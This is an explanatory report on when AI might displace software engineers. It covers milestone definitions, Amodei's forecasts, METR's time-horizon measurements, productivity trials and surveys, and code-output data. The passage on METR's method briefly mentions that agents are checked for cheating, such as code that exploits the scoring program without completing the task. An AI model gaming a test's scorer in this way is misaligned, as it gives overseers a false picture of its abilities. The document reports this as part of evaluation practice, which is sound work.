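# When AI could displace software engineers: forecasts, self-improving AI, and the limits of computing power, energy and adoption

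## What it would mean for AI to displace software engineers

Software engineers design, build and maintain computer programs. Since early 2025, AI systems have written a fast-growing share of the code, and at a few companies they now write nearly all of it. Whether and when engineers will lose their jobs as a result is a separate question. People who argue about it often misunderstand each other, because "AI will do software engineering" can mean at least five different things. Displacement here means a fall in the number of people who work as software engineers, caused by AI. It doesn't include cases where AI takes over some of an engineer's tasks but the engineer keeps the job, or layoffs caused by high interest rates or earlier over-hiring.

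### The job and the tools

Before writing code, software engineers find out what users need, decide what to build and work out a design that fits the existing software. They then write the code and test it, and a colleague reviews the change before it is merged into the shared codebase. The team deploys the result to the machines customers use and maintains it, sometimes for decades. Surveys of how developers spend their time use different categories and give different figures, but writing new code usually takes a minority of the week, often a third or less. Much of the rest goes to meetings, debugging, code review and reading other people's code.

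The mix also changes with seniority. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of AI use at the company that makes the Claude models, gives three examples. A junior engineer is told that the export button is broken and fixes it. A more experienced engineer is asked why a network slows down under heavy load and chooses how to find out. The most senior engineers decide what the team should build next quarter, which involves hardly any typing.

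A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs, tests and changes code over many steps with little human input. It runs a language model in a loop. The model reads some files and proposes an edit or a command, a program carries it out, and the output goes back to the model, which picks the next step. In one case at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and a little text about the problem. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

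Training produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model on actual work.

Forecasters usually give a median date for a milestone, along with 10% and 90% bounds that show how uncertain they are. If a forecaster gives a median of 2031 with bounds of 2028 and 2045, she thinks the milestone is as likely to come before 2031 as after it. She also sees a 10% chance that it comes before 2028, and a 10% chance that it comes after 2045 or never.

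### Five milestones

The claims that people run together are these, in the order in which one would naturally expect them:

1. AI writes most or all of the code.
2. AI can finish most or all of the tasks that engineers do, from the request to the working result.
3. AI does all the coding inside a leading AI company.
4. AI does all the coding at ordinary companies, such as banks, hospitals and supermarket chains.
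5. Fewer people work as software engineers, because of AI.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a similar series of stages. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a podcast interview from early 2026, Patel asked him what "almost there" meant for software engineering. Amodei listed AI writing 90% of the code, then all of it, then doing 90% and later 100% of the tasks, and finally 90% less demand for engineers. He called these "very different benchmarks from each other".

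The first milestone is the weakest. Patel pointed out that compilers, the programs that turn people's code into instructions a processor runs, already write all the lines in a sense, and engineers still have jobs. When code takes almost no effort to produce, people also generate a lot of low-value code they would never have written by hand, so the AI share rises much faster than useful output. For that reason, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an October 2025 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive.

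Finishing tasks is a harder test than writing code, because it also includes setting up machines, testing features and writing memos. But even if an AI can finish nearly every task it is given, a company may still need people to choose the tasks and catch results that look right but are wrong. When one stage of a process speeds up, the slower stages limit the overall pace. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review became a new bottleneck as the volume of code rose. Redwood Research estimated that about half of Anthropic's merged code came from AI in October 2025, but its median date for AI fully automating research engineering at the leading company was around the start of 2032.

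The best-known definition of the third milestone comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its "Automated Coder" is an AI good enough at coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing the engineers would slow the company's work by 40% and losing the AI would slow it by 60%. The company would rather lose the engineers, so the AI would meet the definition. In reality the company can keep both, and engineers whose absence would slow its work by 40% are well worth their salaries. So a forecast that the Automated Coder will arrive in a given year doesn't predict layoffs that year, even at the leading AI company, and it is even less relevant to programmers at an insurance firm.

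The fourth milestone concerns that firm. An AI company has the newest models before anyone else, and some of its staff built the tools. Elsewhere, lawyers have to approve the product, administrators have to change security permissions, and somebody has to rewrite the old program that checks every release. In the Patel interview, Amodei said that a large enterprise in food sales will adopt a given tool many months later than individual developers and start-ups. Patel wasn't convinced. He argued that an AI ought to be easier to bring in than a new employee because it can read a company's whole message archive in minutes, and companies hire new employees all the time. If he is right, slow adoption is partly a sign that the models can't yet do the job. This matters for forecasts because companies can get through approvals and security changes with time and effort, but if the models lack an ability,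 companies have to wait for better ones.

Even automation everywhere would not by itself mean that the fifth milestone had been reached. Amodei told Patel that when models do 100% of *today's* tasks, engineers could still move up to new, higher-level work managing the AI. AI also does some work without replacing anyone. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic lists it among the jobs that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

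The ladder's weakness is that its last milestone, displacement, doesn't have to come after the others. If AI doubles each engineer's output and the employer wants no more software than before, it needs only half as many engineers, even if no task is fully automated. If the employer wants three times as much software, it has to hire. Displacement could therefore begin while AI is still only an assistant, or still not have happened long after the Automated Coder exists.

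### Amodei's forecasts and what came of them

Amodei's predictions are the most quoted, and reporters have more than once presented them as stronger claims than he made. He made the first on 10 March 2025, in an interview transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He thought that within three to six months the world would be "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes "essentially all" of it. In the same answer he said that programmers would still have to specify what the program should do, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. He expected people to become more productive as long as such tasks remained. He thought AI would eventually take over those "little islands" too, but gave no date.

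This forecast concerned the first milestone and had a deadline of September 2025. If "the code" means all the world's code, the forecast failed by a wide margin. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI wrote about 30% of the company's code, and a January 2026 study in *Science* put the share at about 29% for Python functions by US programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub (both cited in Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*).

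The charitable reading is that he meant Anthropic. The newest figure for the company comes from the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before its stock market listing. According to Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, Anthropic reported there that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, but did not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The earlier figures don't all measure the same thing either:

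| Date | What the figure covers at Anthropic | AI share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Merged code | Low single digits | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Merged lines, outside estimate | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | Code company-wide, method not given | 70% to 90% | Nolan |
| May 2026 | Merged lines | Over 80% | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | "Contributions", undefined | Over 90% | Montoro |

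Measured by merged lines of code, the forecast missed its deadline. Amodei did not quite concede this. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant all of the company's code, Amodei said it held on many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research, which quotes the exchange, believed that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. It also said that AI's share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if one counted all useful code, including scripts run once and discarded.

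It is hard to say exactly when Claude's share of merged code passed 90%. The May 2026 figure is conservative, because Anthropic could not trace every line that Claude wrote, and the remainder includes automatically generated code that no human typed. If the September contributions are roughly merged lines, the share passed 90% around the middle of 2026. That is more than a year after Amodei spoke and most of a year after his deadline, but still a very fast change for a company where the share was a few per cent in early 2025. The looser prediction of "essentially all" by March 2026 came true for some individuals. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said in January 2026 that he hadn't written any code himself for more than two months, but a company spokesperson gave Nolan the lower company-wide range in the table.

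In his second, bolder forecast, made on a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that "we might be six to twelve months away" from models that do "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do "end to end". The fullest version of the sentence, in *We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do* (Rahul M, 2026), opens with "I think… I don't know…". He was now talking about tasks, the second milestone, but much of the press took him to mean the fifth. *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers* (Small, 2026) said Amodei believed engineers "may soon be an extinct species", and a round-up of Davos conversations in Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that they were six to twelve months "from being obsolete". Amodei told Patel that people had misread his earlier forecast in the same way, taking it to mean that 90% of engineers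 would no longer be needed. "Those things are worlds apart," he said. In the same interview he gave one or two years for end-to-end coding, a longer window than at Davos.

A few weeks remain before the Davos window closes in January 2027. The closest thing to a test is the figures Anthropic published in September 2026. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development in August, up from none in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. In about 90% of the work, Claude at least did large chunks under close direction. Research includes judgement calls that ordinary programming doesn't, so 26% probably understates the figure for software engineering alone.

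On the most open-ended problems that Anthropic staff gave to Claude Code, 76% of sessions in May 2026 succeeded without corrections, as judged by another copy of Claude. But engineers choose which problems to hand over, and presumably keep back some that they expect to go badly. It is therefore defensible to say that the models can do most of the work they are given, but they do not yet do all of it, even at Anthropic, the company best placed to achieve that.

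None of these numbers measures jobs. Montoro reports that Anthropic's prospectus described engineers who increasingly "direct and review" Claude's work instead of writing code line by line, and put average daily code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. A company with that output might decide it needs fewer engineers, or might find that each one is now more valuable. *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) quotes the amended filing, which adds that Anthropic does not expect to be able to let Claude build successive frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. That is a reason to keep at least some people, whatever the models can do. Outside the AI companies, openings for entry-level engineers have declined as AI-written code has spread, though Nolan notes that nobody has firmly established a link between the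 two. Amodei told Patel that he thinks the last step, a 90% fall in demand for software engineers, will come, but gave no year for it.

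## How long a software task AI can finish

Researchers have measured the second of the five milestones, whether AI can finish the tasks engineers do, more carefully than the others. They usually use the time horizon, a measure that the research nonprofit METR introduced in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert would need. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled engineer five hours.

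Measuring AI by how many hours its tasks would take a human is appealing because hours of work mean something outside the test. A manager can't tell from a model's 60% exam score which jobs she can hand over to it, and an exam stops being useful once models score near 100%. Hours have no upper limit, so forecasters can also extend the trend into the future. This requires several assumptions, which are easiest to see in how METR calculates the number of hours.

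### How METR measures it

METR starts with a collection of tasks. The version it used for most of 2026 had 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people anywhere from seconds to about 30 hours. Typical tasks include implementing a function and training a classifier. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR then times people doing the tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, who get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. About four of them typically attempt each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, a kind of average that one very slow person doesn't distort much. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On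 the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks had too few valid successes, so METR used an expert's estimate instead.

The AI attempts each task six times, with limits on time and on how much text it can generate. METR's staff review suspicious runs for cheating, such as code that exploits the scoring program without completing the task.

The last step is to fit a curve. Let t be a task's human time and p the chance that the model succeeds. METR assumes that

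ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

and finds the α and β that best match each model's successes and failures. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and β sets how much the odds worsen when a task doubles in length. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 80% the odds are 4 to 1 and the left side is about 1.39, which makes the 80% horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

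METR's first estimate of GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). This ratio of 5.5 implies a β of about 0.56. On the same curve, GPT-5 would complete about 36% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon and 24% of tasks four times as long.

The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, though people often mistake it for the time an AI can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would. The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance of success varies widely between them. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of the pairings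 of a model with a task, every run ended the same way, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. Retrying a failed task therefore works less often than a 50% success rate suggests.

METR bases a task's length on how long it takes people it hires, who have never seen the project before. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the codebase might need much less time.

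### From minutes to a working week

According to the March 2025 paper, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3 times a year. GPT-2, from 2019, could complete tasks of about two seconds.

In January 2026 METR brought out version 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170 and 31 long tasks, of eight hours or more, instead of 14. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but the recent trend became steeper. Counting only models since 2023, it fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones. Since 2024 it was 89 days, compared with 109 before. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, so some of the acceleration came from changing the test. These are some of the version 1.1 results:

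| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

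The result in the last row came sooner than a well-informed forecaster expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached about half that. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she expected more than 100 hours on this kind of task by December, though she doubted that her colleagues could make new tasks fast enough to measure it. Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that the suite needed longer ones. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

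Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced a suite of longer tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on this suite, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

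Whether this pace can last depends partly on what caused it. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post about version 1.1, attributed the speed-up since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards the attempts that work. Companies could increase spending on it very quickly because they started from so little. The post forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of the computing budget. The November update still showed tenfold annual growth, so the slowdown hasn't clearly begun. Its doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is a little longer than the 89 days METR reported in January for 2024 onwards, but the two figures come from different tasks, so the difference may not reflect a real slowdown.

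### Extending the line to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times a 40-hour working week, so the horizon has to double about 5.6 times to grow from a week to a year. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 20 months from November 2026, until the middle of 2028. At the old pace of seven months per doubling, it takes about 39 months, until early 2030.

Both dates assume a 50% success rate, which is a poor standard for an employee. If the 80% horizon remains 5.5 times shorter, as it was for GPT-5, reaching the same length at 80% takes another 2.5 doublings. Other lengths of task are also defensible as targets:

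| Target | Success rate | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 50% | 2.1 | 7 months, mid-2027 | 14 months, early 2028 |
| Working month | 80% | 4.5 | 16 months, early 2028 | 32 months, mid-2029 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 50% | 5.6 | 20 months, mid-2028 | 39 months, early 2030 |
| Working year | 80% | 8.1 | 29 months, spring 2029 | 57 months, mid-2031 |
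| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 50% | 9.0 | 32 months, mid-2029 | 63 months, early 2032 |

Forecasters who agree completely about the present could therefore differ by more than four years in their predictions. Banks and hospitals would presumably want a success rate much higher than 80%. Taken literally, GPT-5's curve puts its 99% horizon, the length of task it would complete 99% of the time, at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

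METR's original paper, quoted in *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, gives one reason to think the line will bend upwards. If an AI could do everything human experts can at some success rate, no task would be too long for it, and its horizon at that rate would be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI arrives, growth must become faster than exponential before then.

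Cotra has a more practical reason. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split among several people because each step depends on the one before. A month's work splits more easily, and teams always divide a year's work into pieces. Most year-long software projects may therefore be many shorter tasks put together, and an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to run a project of any size, with some copies managing and others coding. Eighty hours is only one doubling from a working week, but she means an AI that completes such tasks consistently, which requires a success rate well above 50%. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

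The trend could also slow, for example if computing power grows more slowly. The table gives dates for finishing tasks in METR's suite, and even the last row does not directly predict how many engineers will have jobs.

### How much to trust the hours

METR's figures for how long tasks take people are least reliable for the longest tasks, which forecasters care about most. In version 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. Faisal reports that most of the times in the November suite are estimates.

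Even the measured times have opposing biases. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that counting only successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have taken longest tend to give up or fail. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires lack the background a professional would have in her own job.

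*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, estimates how much such errors matter. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's times were all off by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so an error that large would shift the extrapolation by only about four months at the current pace. The analyst couldn't test one bias that might change the trend itself. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks are longer than their listed times, and the true growth has been faster than the chart shows.

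The intervals are a bigger problem when someone compares two models or reads a trend from the last few points. For Opus 4.6, the top of the range is more than 12 times the bottom. If the length of task AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it takes about 13 months to grow that much.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether each doubling of the task length AI can handle represents the same gain in ability. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. The two Berkeley statisticians instead estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, and fitted the shape of the relationship to the data. They found that difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look identical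 on METR's chart. Their model also predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting better than METR's did.

This correction affects estimates for GPT-4-era models more than for current ones. Outside the flat stretch, the relation was close to METR's straight line, and for the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide. *BRIDGE* (2026) likewise found a close fit on METR's tasks, where human time accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate for tasks longer than a day. Every row in the extrapolation table depends on that rate holding. The horizon will rise sharply if month-long tasks are barely harder than week-long ones, as Cotra's argument about splitting them up suggests, but it could stall if they need some ability that shorter tasks don't.

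### Code that passes and code that people accept

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because a program has to score them. METR rates each task on 16 kinds of "messiness", ways in which real work is less neat than a test. The average task has 3.2 of them and none has more than 8, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks. Companies can also train models most easily on problems that can be scored automatically, so the test covers the kind of work on which AI is improving fastest.

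SWE-bench, a well-known test in which AI fixes real problems in open-source projects, uses the projects' own automated tests to decide whether a fix works, whereas in ordinary software work a person decides whether to accept a change. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that when METR had maintainers, the people who run such projects, review AI changes that had passed the tests, they rejected half for poor quality or for ignoring the project's conventions. If that held for tasks of every length, a model would have to pass the tests every time to have a 50% horizon for acceptable code. This standard understates how useful the models are, since human engineers also have changes sent back with comments and then fix them, but the rejections do mean that somebody has to read the code.

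Records from inside AI companies suggest an even larger gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how its agents perform on work assigned by its own researchers. The agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. That would put the 50% horizon for this work at no more than a few hours, compared with about a week for METR's. Results varied widely by task. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which are ordinary but difficult software engineering.

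*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's chart with internal company data at 80% success. It converts each model's score on an index of many benchmarks into the horizon expected on METR's chart. The expected horizon was 33 times the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the one in Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google.

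Part of this gap arises because the two horizons are based on how long tasks take different people. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take METR's newcomer a day or more, so a three-hour task at OpenAI involves more work than a three-hour task on METR's chart. Naam also lists the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. If nobody could do one task in ten, an AI would need to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would sharply lower its measured horizon. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, and neither point easily explains that. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the slower growth persists, forecasts based on METR's doubling time will be too early for real engineering work.

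Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability rankings, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November update also included some tasks that no program can score. In one, models had to design new tests of AI that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, a prominent sceptic of fast timelines, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results. Senior engineers do a lot of this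 sort of work when they decide what to build and whether a design will hold up, so this gap is more serious than one in typing speed or knowledge of a programming language.

People who expect fast progress reply that AI has repeatedly overtaken limits like these, usually sooner than informed people expected. At the end of 2025, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours looked a little high in January and low by March, and METR's January task suite was nearly saturated a month after its release. Results on the design task also give them some support. A year ago METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" on it, and Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar", though the staff still wouldn't use its designs.

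That record is a good reason not to treat any particular failure as permanent. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly AI might overcome the others, because most of the limits it passed so quickly were on work with automatic scoring, where a model can practise millions of times and get immediate feedback. By contrast, it may take months to learn whether a design decision was good. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and METR has only a few of them. Two grades a year apart on one task aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, so there is not yet a trend to extrapolate for tasks that require judgement.

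## How much AI speeds up software engineers

Researchers can study how much faster engineers do their real work with AI, instead of giving AI test tasks. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up an engineer's coding. An uplift of 2x means the engineer does the same coding in half the time, and 1x means AI makes no difference.

The AI Futures Project now prefers uplift to the time horizon as a basis for its forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon the Automated Coder would need, or whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially. The uplift it would need is easier to estimate, because if people hardly contribute to the coding, uplift must be very high, perhaps 20x or 30x. Uplift also covers the messy parts of real jobs that METR's scored tasks leave out. But it is hard to measure, because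 it requires estimating how long the same job would have taken without AI.

### METR's two trials

The most reliable way to measure how much AI speeds up engineers is to randomly assign when they may use it. METR did this in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks, in mature projects the developers had worked on for five years on average. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, so the developers worked at about 0.84 times their speed without it. They believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

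Those tools are now nearly two years old, so the measured slowdown is out of date. The gap between how fast the developers felt they worked and how fast they actually worked is still relevant, because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the 10 developers who had taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more). These are speedups of about 1.22x and 1.04x, and both intervals include no effect.

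METR published the numbers but said they were an unreliable guide. A growing share of developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

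Most of these problems hide the cases where AI helps most, so the true speed-up was probably higher than measured. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) roughly estimated how much higher. The speed-up was 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. If half of all tasks and developers were missing, and the missing half resembled these better cases, the overall speed-up would be about 20%. This estimate can't replace the data METR never collected, but it suggests that selection alone can't easily turn the result into 2x or 3x, because the missing cases would have to be very different from the best ones METR observed.

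METR has considered shorter, better-paid experiments, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. The late-2025 trial still appears to be the newest of its kind, so nobody has measured the much stronger agents released in 2026 in a randomised trial. As AI improves, participants in randomised trials also lose more time on every task they have to do without it.

### What engineers say

A survey is much cheaper, but the answer depends heavily on the question. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of her week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and works at her old speed the rest of the time. If she counts how long this week's tasks would have taken without AI, her uplift is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x. But without AI she would never have built the website, and her research might have been just as good.

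METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers about speed and value separately, between February and April 2026. The median estimate was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for the value of their work, depending on the wording. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who know about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group.

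Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates, with a geometric mean of about 4x compared with having no AI, according to the company's April 2026 report on the model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it took the result seriously and that the result matched its own experience. But only one of the 18 people it asked about the model's strengths and limits thought Anthropic already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer.

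METR has criticised Anthropic's surveys more than once. It objected to the small sample, framing and coarse answer options of a February 2026 survey about an earlier model, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. Anthropic had used that survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low, so METR's complaint was that such surveys are weak evidence in either direction. The later poll on Mythos was larger, with 130 people. In May, METR guessed that Anthropic's staff tend to count low-value tasks at their full length when they answer, as the researcher with the website did.

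In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt proposed a stricter definition of the speedup. It is how much faster Anthropic's staff would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, to make up for losing all AI assistance. His low-confidence guess was 1.55x overall and 1.75x for research engineering. If he came to believe that the answer was 4x, his median forecast for the Automated Coder would fall from four years away to about 1.3, so the ambiguity in one survey question could change his forecast by more than two and a half years.

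### Counting the code

Epoch AI studied the output of 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch added up the hours for each person's working day. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of those days produced work that would have taken an estimated 24 hours or more without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Nearly all of the rise came in 2026. About three-quarters of the days produced less than 12 hours' worth.

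Epoch treats these hours as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built things differently. METR (2026) gives the same caveat for its analysis of how seven of its staff used Claude Code in January. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5x to 13x on the tasks where they used it, but METR's analyst thought the true productivity gain was much lower.

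The largest numbers come from Anthropic. Compared with the average for 2021 to 2024, each contributor merged 2.5 times as much code in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times as much in the second. Anthropic's prospectus gives a figure for the third quarter of more than 45 times the 2024 level. That would mean more than a fivefold rise in three months, so Anthropic may have changed what it counts.

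Commit counts offer a rough check. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's study of its own workforce, reports that commits (saved sets of changes) per engineer had risen 5.1-fold since December 2025. Multiplying 5.1 by the 2.5x of late 2025 gives about 13x, far below 45x. Either the average commit has become more than three times as long, or the two figures measure different things.

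The workforce study has better evidence that agents cause some of the increase. It compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and the adopters began to add much more code. Engineers deleted or reverted AI-written code no more often than code written by people, which counts against the idea that the extra code is mostly broken. But the code may still not have been worth writing, because engineers have little reason to delete something harmless, such as a dashboard, even if it isn't useful. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that output rose when they followed the same employee over time, which rules out the possibility that adopters were simply more productive people. But the adopters chose when to start, and an engineer might take up agents just as she begins a project that needs a lot of code.

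### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the work

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the overall gain when only part of a job becomes faster. If coding takes a share p of an engineer's time and AI speeds it up by a factor s, her total output rises by

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If a software engineer spends half her working time coding, doubling her coding speed raises her output by a third, and a tenfold speedup raises it to 1.82 times the old level. Even if coding took no time, her output could at most double, because the other half of the job would remain. Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25% to 35% of the software development cycle, which lowers the maximum to between 1.33 and 1.54 times the old level.

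When Anthropic employees work with an agent in a session, it spends about 80% of the time waiting for them. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. The share of work spent managing agents has risen from 10% to 22%, so AI has added to the part of the job that isn't coding. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, agrees that people are the bottleneck but points out that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

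Coding and other work can partly replace each other. For example, an engineer can build three versions of a feature instead of spending a week deciding which is best. Amdahl's law leaves this out because it assumes that the two always go together in fixed proportions. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code to estimate how much of this substitution happens. If the proportions were fixed and coding was half the job, other work could at most double, and the amount of code worth writing could only double with it. Researchers who spend their time sensibly would then not have written eight times as much.

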